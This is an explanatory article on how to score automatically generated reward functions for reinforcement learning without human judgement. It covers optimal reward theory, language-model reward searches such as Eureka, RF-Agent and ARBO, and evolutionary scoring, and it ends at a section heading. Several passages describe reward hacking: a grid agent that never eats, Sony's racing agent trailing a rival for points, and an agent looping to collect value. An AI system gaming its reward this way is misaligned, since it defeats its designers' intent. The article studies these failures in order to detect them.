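# How to measure the quality of an automatically generated reward function without human judgement

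## What it means to score a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that it receives after each action. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. Engineers have trained programs this way to play games, race cars and control simulated robots, usually with a reward function that someone wrote by hand and revised many times. Language models can now write hundreds of reward functions. Many are bad, and people cannot check them as fast as the models write them, so researchers have looked for a measure of quality that a machine can compute on its own.

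### Reward, return and value

Researchers call the learner an agent and everything it acts on its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One run through the environment, with all its states and actions, is a trajectory, and the total reward along it is the return:

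G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

The score applies to the reward function, which stays the same throughout training. Many learning algorithms also build a value function, which is the agent's own estimate of the return it can expect from a given state. Newcomers often confuse the two. A square next to some food may carry no reward and still gain a high value, because food tends to follow. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compare the reward function to the drives that evolution fixes in an animal before birth, and the value function to what the animal learns during its life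 about how to satisfy them.

A reward function together with a discount factor ranks everything that could happen. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that arrives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Anyone who would rather the car stayed parked has found a fault in the reward function that a better learning algorithm will not fix. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) therefore separates the problem of maximising a given reward efficiently from that of finding a reward worth maximising.

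### Where the candidates come from

The most direct reward for a task is often useless for training. A robot that earns one point for opening a cabinet and nothing otherwise may move around for a very long time without ever opening it, so the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as touching the handle, then run the training, watch the result and adjust. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

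Programs can now write reward functions. Typically a language model gets a description of the task and a list of the variables it may use, such as positions and speeds, and returns a short piece of code. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an AI driver for a racing video game. The language model builds each reward function as a weighted sum of simpler components, and the system sends back any code that fails to run on random inputs. A candidate is an automatically generated reward function that has yet to be scored.

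A search procedure then tries to improve on the first batch. Many imitate evolution by keeping the candidates with the best scores, changing them a little or combining parts of two, and scoring the results. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several language-model roles. An "Explorer" looks for novel reward functions, a "Guardian" makes cautious refinements, and an "Evolver" recombines the best ones so far. *RF-Agent* (2026) instead uses tree search, treating reward design as a series of decisions.

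Candidates can also come from data. A program collects comparisons between pairs of trajectories and fits a reward function to them, usually on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)),

so that equal returns mean a coin toss and a large difference in return means near certainty. Fitting consists of adjusting the reward function until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, combine this with language models. For a pandemic lockdown policy, the models might propose measurable features such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the rules. Comparisons between imagined outcomes then settle how much weight each feature gets.

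Evaluating a candidate reward function is the slow part. The common method is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does, and both steps take a lot of time. A production-quality Gran Turismo agent takes about ten days to train on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues cut training to a fifth of its normal length while they searched. Someone then has to judge the results. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) sampled 400 candidates per task; at two minutes of viewing each, one task would take a person more than thirteen hours. Side-by-side comparison scales worse, because five agents make ten pairs and sixteen make 120. Automating the judging removes only the viewing time. *RF-Agent* still needs a training run for every candidate, which its conclusion lists as a limitation.

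### The reward generation problem

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, state the task formally. In slightly simplified notation, the aim is to find

r* = argmax F(L(r)), over all r in R.

R is the set of reward functions under consideration. L is the whole training process, including the learning algorithm, environment and training time. It takes a reward function r and returns a trained agent. F is the fitness function, which takes the trained agent and returns a score that measures how well it did. The "argmax" is the r that gives the highest score. A program for this problem has an inner loop, which trains an agent on one candidate, and an outer loop, which scores the candidates and picks or alters them. The scheme derives from Singh, Lewis and Barto's definition of an optimal reward function.

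Since F already measures success, it can sometimes serve as the reward, but the formula does not require r to resemble F. F may provide feedback only at the end of a run, or so rarely that the agent learns nothing from it, and then training on a different reward function can lead to a higher F than training on F itself.

The score also depends partly on luck, which the formula doesn't show. Training involves random numbers, so the same reward function can produce a good agent in one run and a poor one in another. Cardenoso and Caarls trained each of their final candidates five times, once with the random seed from the search and four times with new ones. Only the four runs with new seeds should matter to someone who wants to reuse the reward function, though someone who needs just one good policy can keep the one from a lucky run and discard the reward function.

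F must itself be written or generated. Cardenoso and Caarls have language models derive it from a description of the task. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues assume that no usable F exists during the search, because "good sportsmanship" on a racetrack is hard to define and a good criterion may be as hard to write as a good reward.

### Three candidates in a world with food

An example with invented numbers shows why F has to be separate from r. An agent lives on a grid that holds one piece of food at a time. It can eat from a neighbouring square, and then the food vanishes and a new piece appears ten moves away. Each meal takes eleven steps, ten to move and one to eat, so no agent can eat more than 90 times in 1,000 steps. The designer wants the agent to eat as often as possible, so F is the number of meals.

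Candidate A gives one point per meal. Candidate B gives one point per meal and 0.01 for every move that brings the agent closer to food. Candidate C gives one point for every step that begins next to food and nothing for eating. Suppose that training on each, for the same length of time, turns out as follows (totals without discounting):

| Candidate | Meals per 1,000 steps | Agent's total under its own reward function |
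|---|---|---|
| A: eating | 60 | 60 |
| B: eating, plus a little for approaching | 90 | 99.1 |
| C: being near food | 0 | 990 |

C's agent walks to the first piece of food in ten moves and stands beside it for the remaining 990 steps. Eating would make the food disappear and leave the agent without reward for ten moves, so the best policy under C is never to eat. An outer loop that picked the candidate with the highest total would pick C. The totals also aren't on a common scale. Multiplying every reward in A by 100 raises the total for its agent's 60 meals to 6,000, though A still ranks every behaviour exactly as before.

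Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and people write reward functions like C too. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write one for a similar grid, in which the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever, because rewards add up, even though each number looks sensible by itself. Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task for every placement of food and water. Most had judged how good each situation was at a single moment without considering how the rewards would accumulate, and someone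 reading machine-written reward code could make the same mistake just as easily.

Professional teams have the same problem. Mathewson recounts that when Sony's racing agent was rewarded for progress around the track, it learned to follow a fast opponent and collect points without risking a crash. It did this until the designers added a reward for overtaking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that more capable agents often earn more of the flawed reward and less of the true one than weaker agents do. In the food example, a half-trained C agent would reach a few meals by accident, and with further training it would stop reaching them.

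### Usefulness and fidelity

A reward function can be good in two ways. It can be useful, meaning that training on it produces a good agent, or faithful, meaning that it ranks outcomes the way its designer intends. Muslimani and colleagues call faithfulness reward alignment. C is neither useful nor faithful, while A is more faithful than B but less useful. A counts meals, so its ranking matches the designer's perfectly, but its agent receives no signal until it happens to eat and ends up with 60 meals. B's agent gets a hint at every step and reaches 90.

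B loses some fidelity in exchange. An agent that paces back and forth for 1,000 steps approaches the food 500 times and earns 5 points under B without eating. An agent that eats three meals and then stands still earns 3.3. B therefore ranks the pacer higher, although the designer would not. The error is harmless while the agent can reach the food, because the best policy under B is still to eat 90 times. If the food is behind glass, however, B rewards pacing more than standing still or looking elsewhere.

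The two qualities call for different tests. Measuring usefulness requires training an agent on the reward function, and the result depends partly on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, then ranked them again after changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). A usefulness score therefore means very little unless it is reported with the learning algorithm and its settings.

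Checking fidelity doesn't require training an agent on the candidate, but it does require some standard of what the designer intends. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, rank 500 trajectories with the candidate and again with a trusted reward function, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. High agreement does not guarantee that an agent will learn anything, as A shows.

Closeness to an expert's reward function is an unreliable measure of either quality. In Gran Turismo, it was only weakly related to how well the agents raced (a correlation of −0.177 with finishing position), and a few of Eureka's reward functions correlated negatively with the human-written ones but still trained much better agents. These results are stronger evidence against this measure than against fidelity itself, because an expert's reward function also contains hints like B's and is an imperfect record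 of what the expert wanted.

### Five positions

Researchers disagree about what should replace human judgement. Some score a candidate reward function by how well an agent trained on it performs the task, using a fitness function such as meals eaten or races won. Others place agents with different reward functions in a simulated world and favour the functions whose agents survive and reproduce. A third group judges a candidate by how closely its rankings agree with a stored reference, which may be a trusted reward function, a set of preferences, demonstrations or verified answers. A fourth uses a judge model, an AI model that writes the criterion or compares the trained agents. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that nobody yet knows what the right reward function for a highly capable agent would look like, and that no score can be trusted until there is a theory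 of good rewards.

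## Scoring by what the trained agent achieves

The effect of a reward function depends on how a particular learner responds to it in the time available, which is seldom clear from the code. The surest way to find out is to train an agent and measure what it achieves. Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2009, while trying to explain why animals find activities such as play and exploration rewarding when these do nothing directly for survival. They proposed that evolution favours any reward that makes a learning animal more successful over its whole life. Their experiments measured success by food eaten, though the definition also covers agents scored by births and deaths.

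### The optimal reward function

A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition as a formula, of which Cardenoso and Caarls's argmax F(L(r)) is a shorter version. In slightly simplified notation, the optimal reward function is

r* = argmax 𝔼_{E∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [F(h)], over all r in R_A.

A is the learner, with its algorithm fixed, and R_A is the set of reward functions it can use, given what it can sense and remember. P is a probability distribution over environments, and E is one environment drawn from it. The history h contains everything that happens during A's lifetime of learning in E under the reward function r, and F scores that history. The two 𝔼 signs denote averages over environments and over the randomness within each lifetime.

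F covers the agent's whole life, including the early part when it still performs badly, so a reward function that leads to perfect behaviour too late gets a low score. Averaging F over environments prevents the reward function from encoding the map of a single environment. The reward function can capture only what the environments have in common, such as food being in boxes, and each agent has to learn where the boxes are in its environment.

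The definition also guarantees that the best reward function in R_A does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly. This is because R_A must include the fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness goes up. Experiments are needed to determine whether the best function does any better, and by how much.

### Thirst, boxes and hidden worms

The hungry-thirsty experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change between lifetimes. Fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table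 with an estimated return for every action in every state, corrects the estimates after each step, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

Singh and colleagues searched by brute force, trying 3,240 reward functions. Each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each reward function, they drew a sample of environments, ran a new learner through a full life in each, and averaged the fitness. They repeated this for a range of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best average for each reward function, so each was scored with a learner tuned to it.

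Many of the 3,240 reward functions beat every fitness-based one. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for being neither. The gap of 0.04 between the first two numbers matters most, because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. It acts as a small penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, and performance peaked sharply at 0.04. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too seldom. A person writing the reward by hand might think of penalising thirst but would be unlikely to guess the right amount.

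The boxes experiment uses the same grid, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the state of the boxes and on hunger but not on the agent's location. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no reward function could produce any fitness before step 10,000.

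The best reward function again beat the best fitness-based one in both conditions. When food was available throughout, it gave the hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half-open, whether or not the agent went on to eat. When food arrived late, it penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 for most steps but only 0.01 when a box was half-open, so opening boxes brought the smallest penalty. The agent practised opening boxes during the half of its life without food, then collected food at a nearly constant rate once it appeared. An agent with the fitness-based reward only started learning that boxes led to food at that point.

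The winning agents also ran back and forth between the two boxes. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box takes fewer, so running between them yields more food than waiting. Agents trained on the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents trained on some other reward functions kept both boxes open even longer than the winning agents did, but neglected to eat.

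The largest difference came from a third experiment, which Singh and colleagues added in 2010. An agent lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. The agent cannot see the worm until it reaches it, and after it eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent plans with a model of its surroundings built from experience. This model predicts what comes next using only what the agent observes now, so it wrongly predicts worms in places where the agent has found them before, even if the agent has just looked there.

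This agent ate about 1.1 worms in a lifetime with the fitness-based reward, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function combined a small reward for eating with a much larger one for doing things the agent hadn't done recently, and the agent using it ate about 409. Rewarding exploration led the agent to visit each corridor in turn, which compensated for its faulty model but didn't correct it.

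### A score belongs to a reward function and its learner

An agent can be more successful when it is rewarded for something other than success. Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), attributes this to the agent's limits. If an agent had unlimited time, memory and computing power, no reward would work better than the designer's own goal. Real agents are limited, and a different reward can correct some of the errors these limits cause. Sorg borrows an analogy from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake after someone has told them it is harmless. People are poor at telling snakes apart, and learning by experience can be fatal, so a general fear serves them better than trying to judge each snake.

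Sorg's clearest demonstration uses a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Worms are easy to eat. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, and it often fails because it takes a random action one time in ten. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward function at each length.

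| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | None | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

When the agent's lifespan is in the middle range, it has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best reward function punishes fishing, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm. Anyone who checked this reward function against the designer's preferences would reject it, yet it produces the best agent for that lifespan. This is probably the best argument for judging reward functions by their results.

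The same result shows that a score depends on the learner and its circumstances as well as on the reward function. A reward function that is best for a life of 25,000 steps is badly wrong for one of 50,000, even though the grid, the algorithm and the designer's goal haven't changed. Sorg also found that the more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before fishing was worthwhile. This dependence makes it less surprising that Booth and colleagues found almost no correlation between rankings of reward functions at two learning rates.

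Sorg tested the explanation directly by varying how far ahead an agent could plan in the corridor grid, with the worm now visible. An agent there never needs to look more than eight steps ahead. A different reward function improved the agent only at planning depths between zero and eight, in some cases by as much as two extra steps of planning would have. At depth zero the agent acts randomly whatever its reward, and from depth eight onwards the designer's own goal already produces the best behaviour. With the worm hidden again, the best reward function made up for much, but not all, of the effect of the agent's limits. The agent reached 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.115 for an agent that properly kept track of where it had looked.

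If rewards compensate for a learner's weaknesses, they should carry over to new environments that expose the same weakness, and Sorg found some evidence of this. One environment had a dark room in which the agent could not tell two squares apart. The other, a windy world, had a fan that blew the agent off course in a direction its model couldn't predict. The same learner did badly in both when its only reward was for eating. In each case the best reward function heavily penalised the agent for visiting places where its predictions had been wrong, and the agent then took the longer, more predictable route. In the windy world, the reward function found in the dark-room environment raised the agent's score from 0.034 to 0.078 worms per step, close to the 0.081 achieved with the reward function found in the windy world itself. The evidence is limited to two small grids, but it suggests that a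 reward function's good score is more likely to hold when the environment changes than when the learner changes.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. These rewards seem safer than a reward function that conflicts with the designer's goal. Singh and colleagues reply that keeping the best policy unchanged is of little use to an agent that will never reach it. The effect of shaping rewards also fades with experience, whereas the agent looking for hidden worms has to keep exploring all its life.

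### Searching with programs, gradients and language models

Trying every reward function works only when there are few of them. The 54,000 in the boxes experiment are combinations of seven numbers, each restricted to a handful of values, and every added variable multiplies the total. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which evolves reward functions written as small computer programs. It still scored each reward function by the agent's fitness across a sample of environments.

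In the hungry-thirsty world, the evolved programs beat the winner of the exhaustive search even with only hunger and thirst as inputs, because they could use any number rather than only those on a fixed list. Adding the agent's position improved them slightly. Niekum then added two or four variables containing random integers. The search learned to ignore them and slowed only a little, which suggested that it could handle larger problems where nobody knows in advance which variables matter. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) is a full journal article on the method.

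*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) uses a more directed search. The method works backwards through an agent's recorded life, calculates how a small change in each reward would have altered the agent's fitness, and adjusts the rewards in the direction that increases fitness. In the hungry-thirsty world, this took a little over 100 lifetimes and minutes of computing instead of hours, and the resulting reward function was almost as good as the best one found by exhaustive search. However, the experimenter must know the equation for fitness and be able to differentiate it.

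Dabney and Barto also tested a perfect value function, which gives the best achievable return from every state, as a reward function. It did no better than random negative numbers. The agent found a loop of states with positive values away from the goal and kept collecting from them, because rewards add up over time and values already include future rewards. This reward function looks ideal, and a person might well have approved it by inspection alone, but measuring the agent's progress showed the failure immediately.

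These methods needed a compact list of variables and many short lifetimes. In 2023, Eureka made the approach practical for complex simulated robots by having a language model write reward functions in batches. The model receives the task description and part of the simulator's source code. The system trains an agent on each candidate and scores the agent with the task's own metric. It then returns the best candidate's code to the language model, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. If one part hardly changed, the learner couldn't influence it, and the model can rewrite or remove it. Across 29 environments, Eureka's rewards produced better agents than rewards written by experts did on 83% of the tasks.

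### What the searches achieve now

Eureka builds each new batch on a single candidate, so a promising idea that did badly on its first trial is lost. *RF-Agent* (February 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree, where each branch records a sequence of revisions. It chooses which candidate to develop next by the highest value of

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N) + v).

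Q reflects the task score of the candidate and of the best candidates derived from it, rescaled by the lowest and highest values. N is the number of times the search has visited the candidate, and N_parent is the same count for its parent, so the square-root term favours less-visited branches. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level agent. It helps early on, when nearly every measured score is zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search proceeds, so measured results gradually count for more.

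The task metrics are short tests. A robot arm succeeds if the cabinet door is open past a set point, and a four-legged "ant" is scored by the distance it covers. Some metrics are only rough measures of the task. The test for pouring water from a kettle checks only whether the spout is close to the bucket, not whether any water goes in. This lends some support to the objection that a good metric can be as hard to write as a good reward.

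On seven tasks in Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, each method could try 80 candidate reward functions. A score of 0 matches training directly on the task metric, and a score of 1 matches training on the expert's reward. With GPT-4o as the language model, *RF-Agent*, the newer method, averaged 2.68 and Eureka averaged 2.00. Much of both averages comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The expert's reward achieved a success rate of only 0.11 there, so *RF-Agent*'s rate of 0.79 gave it a score above 10. Without that task, the averages fall to about 1.34 and 1.19, so *RF-Agent* still beats Eureka and both still beat the experts, but by much smaller margins.

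In *Beyond Scripted Search* (September 2026), Li, Tan and Wang argue that even tree search wastes most of the information it produces. In seven of their tree-search runs, 77% of the candidates neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Their system, ARBO, gives a language-model agent the whole record, including failed candidates, error messages and the training curve of each part of the reward. The agent searches these files with ordinary software tools, keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, and writes the next batch of candidates. A separate program trains and scores them. The agent cannot run that program or change its records, so it can raise its scores only through the reward functions it writes.

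Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other methods on ten tasks from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two simulated hands must work together to catch objects, stack blocks or open bottles. Two of these methods, REvolve and ShinkaEvolve, evolve populations of programs. A third, R★, alternates between changing a reward's structure and tuning its numbers. Every method used the same language model and could try 128 candidates.

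| Search method | What the next candidate builds on | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARBO (Li and colleagues) | Whatever the agent looks up in the full record | 0.918 |
| Eureka | The best candidate of the previous batch | 0.792 |
| ShinkaEvolve | High scorers from an archive | 0.741 |
| *RF-Agent* | A promising branch of the tree | 0.707 |
| REvolve | High scorers from a population | 0.655 |
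| R★ | The best candidate so far, or parts of two good ones | 0.640 |
| No search | Success itself serves as the reward | 0.014 |

The last row matters most for the argument. An agent trained directly on the success measure made almost no progress, while every search that used the same measure only to choose between reward functions reached at least 0.64. That gap is far larger than any difference between the search methods. Singh and colleagues had shown the same effect on small grids, and here it holds for difficult robot tasks.

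The order of those methods is less certain. *RF-Agent* beat Eureka on the same ten tasks in its own experiments, with 512 candidates and a different language model, but lost to it here. Each score in the table is the best from up to 128 candidates, all trained with one random seed, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. ARBO's lead depends on the kind of task. It was largest in running a simulated power grid, where most of the other methods failed to complete a single four-week scenario. In controlling traffic lights, where the agent gets feedback on delays at every step, all the methods scored nearly the same. ARBO also needs a capable language model, and it gained almost nothing with one that does not reason before answering.

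### The cost of training every candidate

Each score of this kind requires a full training run. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a run took an average of nine minutes for a single road junction and 134 minutes for the kettle task, so training 128 candidates for the kettle one after another would take about 286 hours, or nearly twelve days. ARBO reduces the number of runs. After 64 candidates, its average on the manipulation tasks was already higher than any other method reached with 128. However, its language model processes about 45 times as much text per candidate as Eureka's does. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile when each training run takes an hour, but less so when it takes a few minutes.

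The alternative is to use less compute for most of the scores. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, May 2026) does this for robots that have to cross a crowd without bumping into people. Its search has three stages, each more realistic than the one before and requiring more compute.

No training takes place in the first stage. The researchers start with recorded trips through many crowd scenes, with several different trips for each scene. A simple rule ranks the trips in a scene, looking first at success, then at progress and then at collisions. Each candidate reward function ranks the same trips by the total reward it would have given them. The candidate's score is

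S(r) = average over scenes and moments of ρ(rule's ranking, ranking by r),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Scoring a whole generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor. A language model uses the scores to alter and combine the candidates over several generations. The survivors go to a second stage, which trains a small, quick policy on each and lets the language model revise the code in light of the results. Only the third stage trains full policies, for a few rounds.

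When human behaviour varied randomly, the robot trained on EvoNav's reward reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 89.4% for an expert's reward, 86.7% for Eureka's, and 91.4% for CARD's, another method that filters candidates before training. EvoNav's robot also had the fewest collisions. However, it got in people's way more than the expert's robot did, scoring 7.7 on a measure of intrusion compared with 4.2. The rule that ranks trips in the first stage does not consider intrusion.

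This approach depends on the early, low-compute stages ranking candidates in roughly the same order as full training would. Zhao and colleagues designed the search to preserve that order and accept less accuracy in the scores themselves. The final success rates are indirect evidence that this works. They show that good candidates passed the early stages, but not how many better ones those stages discarded. A direct test would fully train a random sample of candidates, including rejected ones, and compare the resulting ranking with the one from the early stages.

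Some disagreement is to be expected. The first stage measures fidelity, and a faithful reward function can still be hard to learn from. In the earlier food example, the candidate that only counted meals would rank recorded trips perfectly but train a worse agent than the candidate with hints. Short training runs are biased in a different way, towards reward functions that produce good results early in training. The Gran Turismo team took that risk when it cut training to a fifth of the normal length during its search. In Sorg's world of worms and fish, a search that stopped every run at 20,000 steps would choose a reward function that punishes fishing, which would be a poor choice for an agent that lived for 50,000 steps.

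## Scoring by survival and reproduction

Scoring a reward function by task results requires someone to define the task. That is easy for a robot that has to open a cabinet, but much harder for an animal or any other agent that does many things at once in a changing world. Some researchers therefore score reward functions without defining a task. They place agents with different reward functions in a simulated world with limited food, where each agent learns from its own rewards and the agents feed, breed and die. Offspring inherit their parents' reward functions with small changes. A reward function spreads through the population if agents learn useful behaviour from it, and disappears if it leads them to starve. Researchers don't need a separate fitness function because they can measure a reward function's success by how common it becomes.

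### The case for leaving success undefined

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that some worlds have no unique measure of success. An animal in an ecosystem pursues several goals at once, and both the animal and its problems change over time. Its small goals also affect its large ones in ways nobody has worked out. For example, a reward for eating may make animals live longer and so enlarge the population, although population size isn't part of the reward function. Some measure might capture success at the population level, but Bailey does not expect anyone to find a single correct one.

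Bailey also sees drawbacks in four alternatives. A large reward for each surviving offspring would come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour would not help in situations nobody has recorded. An agent rewarded for novelty might abandon a habit that keeps it alive for a newer one. An explicit fitness function would commit the agents to an objective the modeller chose in advance, which may not suit later conditions. Survival avoids these drawbacks because agents that behave badly enough die out.

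Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares an agent's reward function to the internal measures a company uses to judge its progress. If a company's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of information about millions of decisions, and nobody could tell whether to blame the accountant, the location or bad luck. Learning this way would take a great many failed companies, so real companies rely on faster measures, such as the number of daily users. A company may improve a misleading measure for years while losing money, but bankruptcy eventually stops it. Similarly, a reward function gives an agent fast, detailed feedback that may be wrong, while death and reproduction give slow, crude feedback that corrects the reward function in the long run.

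One of Gwern's examples is a DeepMind system that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could earn many of these rewards and still lose the match, so an outer loop replaced the weaker agents in a population of 30 with altered copies of better ones, and altered their internal rewards too. But the outer loop selected for winning, a goal the designers had chosen, so the example supports using a slow outer loop more than it supports scoring by survival.

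Evolution also requires reliable copying, and Gwern thinks companies improve so little over the decades because they cannot copy themselves. Reward functions in a simulation can be copied exactly, so the evolutionary argument fits them better than companies. The learner must also be unable to switch off the outer signal. Doctors once gave gloves and socks that warned of heat and pressure to patients who could not feel pain, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, some patients turned them off, did the dangerous thing, and turned them on again.

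The usual objection is that the programmer still decides much of the outcome. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), a survey, quotes Thomas Ray, who built a world of self-copying programs called Tierra, as arguing that organisms must reproduce by themselves because otherwise the simulator has already determined what selection will favour. The survey also reports the reply that a programmer always has to design some of the reproduction process in advance. There is still little evidence on how far a simulation can go without a fitness function. *Genesis* (2026) introduces a platform for studying this and says that no earlier work had measured what happens with no fitness function at all.

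### Early simulations and robots

The idea of inheriting a standard and learning by it goes back to *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992). Each agent in that study inherited two neural networks. One chose actions and changed as the agent learned. The other stayed fixed for life and evaluated the agent's situation, and its output guided the changes to the first. The fixed network therefore served as an inherited reward function. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics, the main finding was that learning and evolution together produced better-adapted populations than either alone. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) added that an animal's inborn way of evaluating its actions, such as finding injuries painful, has to evolve along with the actions it evaluates.

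Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, applied the approach to robots. They had only a few robots, so each one hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. The agents learned basic survival behaviours by reinforcement learning. Across generations, evolution adjusted their reward functions, learning settings and way of choosing between behaviours. When two agents mated, they exchanged genes, and each one's chance of producing offspring depended on its energy level at that moment. No agent received information about another's fitness. The researchers compared this scheme with ordinary centralised selection in simulation, then transferred the results to two real robots.

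### Survival as a probability

One can also try to derive a reward function directly from the goal of survival. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) starts from an agent whose probability of surviving each step depends on its current state. If the probabilities for successive steps are p₀, p₁, p₂, …, the chance of surviving a whole trajectory is their product, and the best policy is the one that maximizes the average of this product.

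Reinforcement learning adds rewards up instead of multiplying them. Logarithms turn products into sums, so Yoshida proposes the reward

r_t = log p_t.

The reward is 0 when survival is certain and negative otherwise. A step with a 99% chance of survival gives −0.01, and one with a 50% chance gives −0.69.

An agent trained on this reward does not maximise quite the right quantity. The two are related by

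log 𝔼[p₀ × p₁ × … × p_{T−1}] ≥ 𝔼[log p₀ + log p₁ + … + log p_{T−1}],

where 𝔼 is the average over the trajectories that a policy produces and T is the number of steps. The left side is the logarithm of the policy's chance of survival, and the right side is its expected total reward without discounting. Training raises the right side, which is a lower bound on the left. Yoshida reaches this bound by way of a standard two-step procedure from statistics. The first step looks for the policy whose trajectories best match those of agents that survived, and the second adopts it.

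An invented example shows how the two sides can rank the same options differently. One route gives an agent a 50% chance of survival. Another gives a 90% chance half the time and a 20% chance the other half, or 55% overall. The second route is better for survival, but an agent trained on Yoshida's reward would take the first, because the average logarithm of its survival probability is higher (−0.69 compared with −0.86). The formula therefore makes agents somewhat more cautious than is best for survival.

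Yoshida tested the reward in a three-by-three grid containing one piece of food and one of poison. The agent was not told which was which. Its battery lost one percentage point per step and gained five from food. The chance of surviving a step was exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the battery level, and eating poison halved that chance. Without poison, survival was certain at 60, about 90% likely at 50 and about 41% at 30. Levels above 60 were dangerous too, so the agent had to learn when to stop eating. An agent that acted at random typically died within 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer and kept its battery close to 60, and in the typical test run it ate no poison.

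This is a clean result, but Yoshida had to write the survival formula, including the ideal battery level and the harm done by poison. Yoshida suggests that animals may get this knowledge from evolution. The formula also leaves out reproduction. Yoshida notes that other reward functions may teach the same behaviour faster.

### Counting copies of genes

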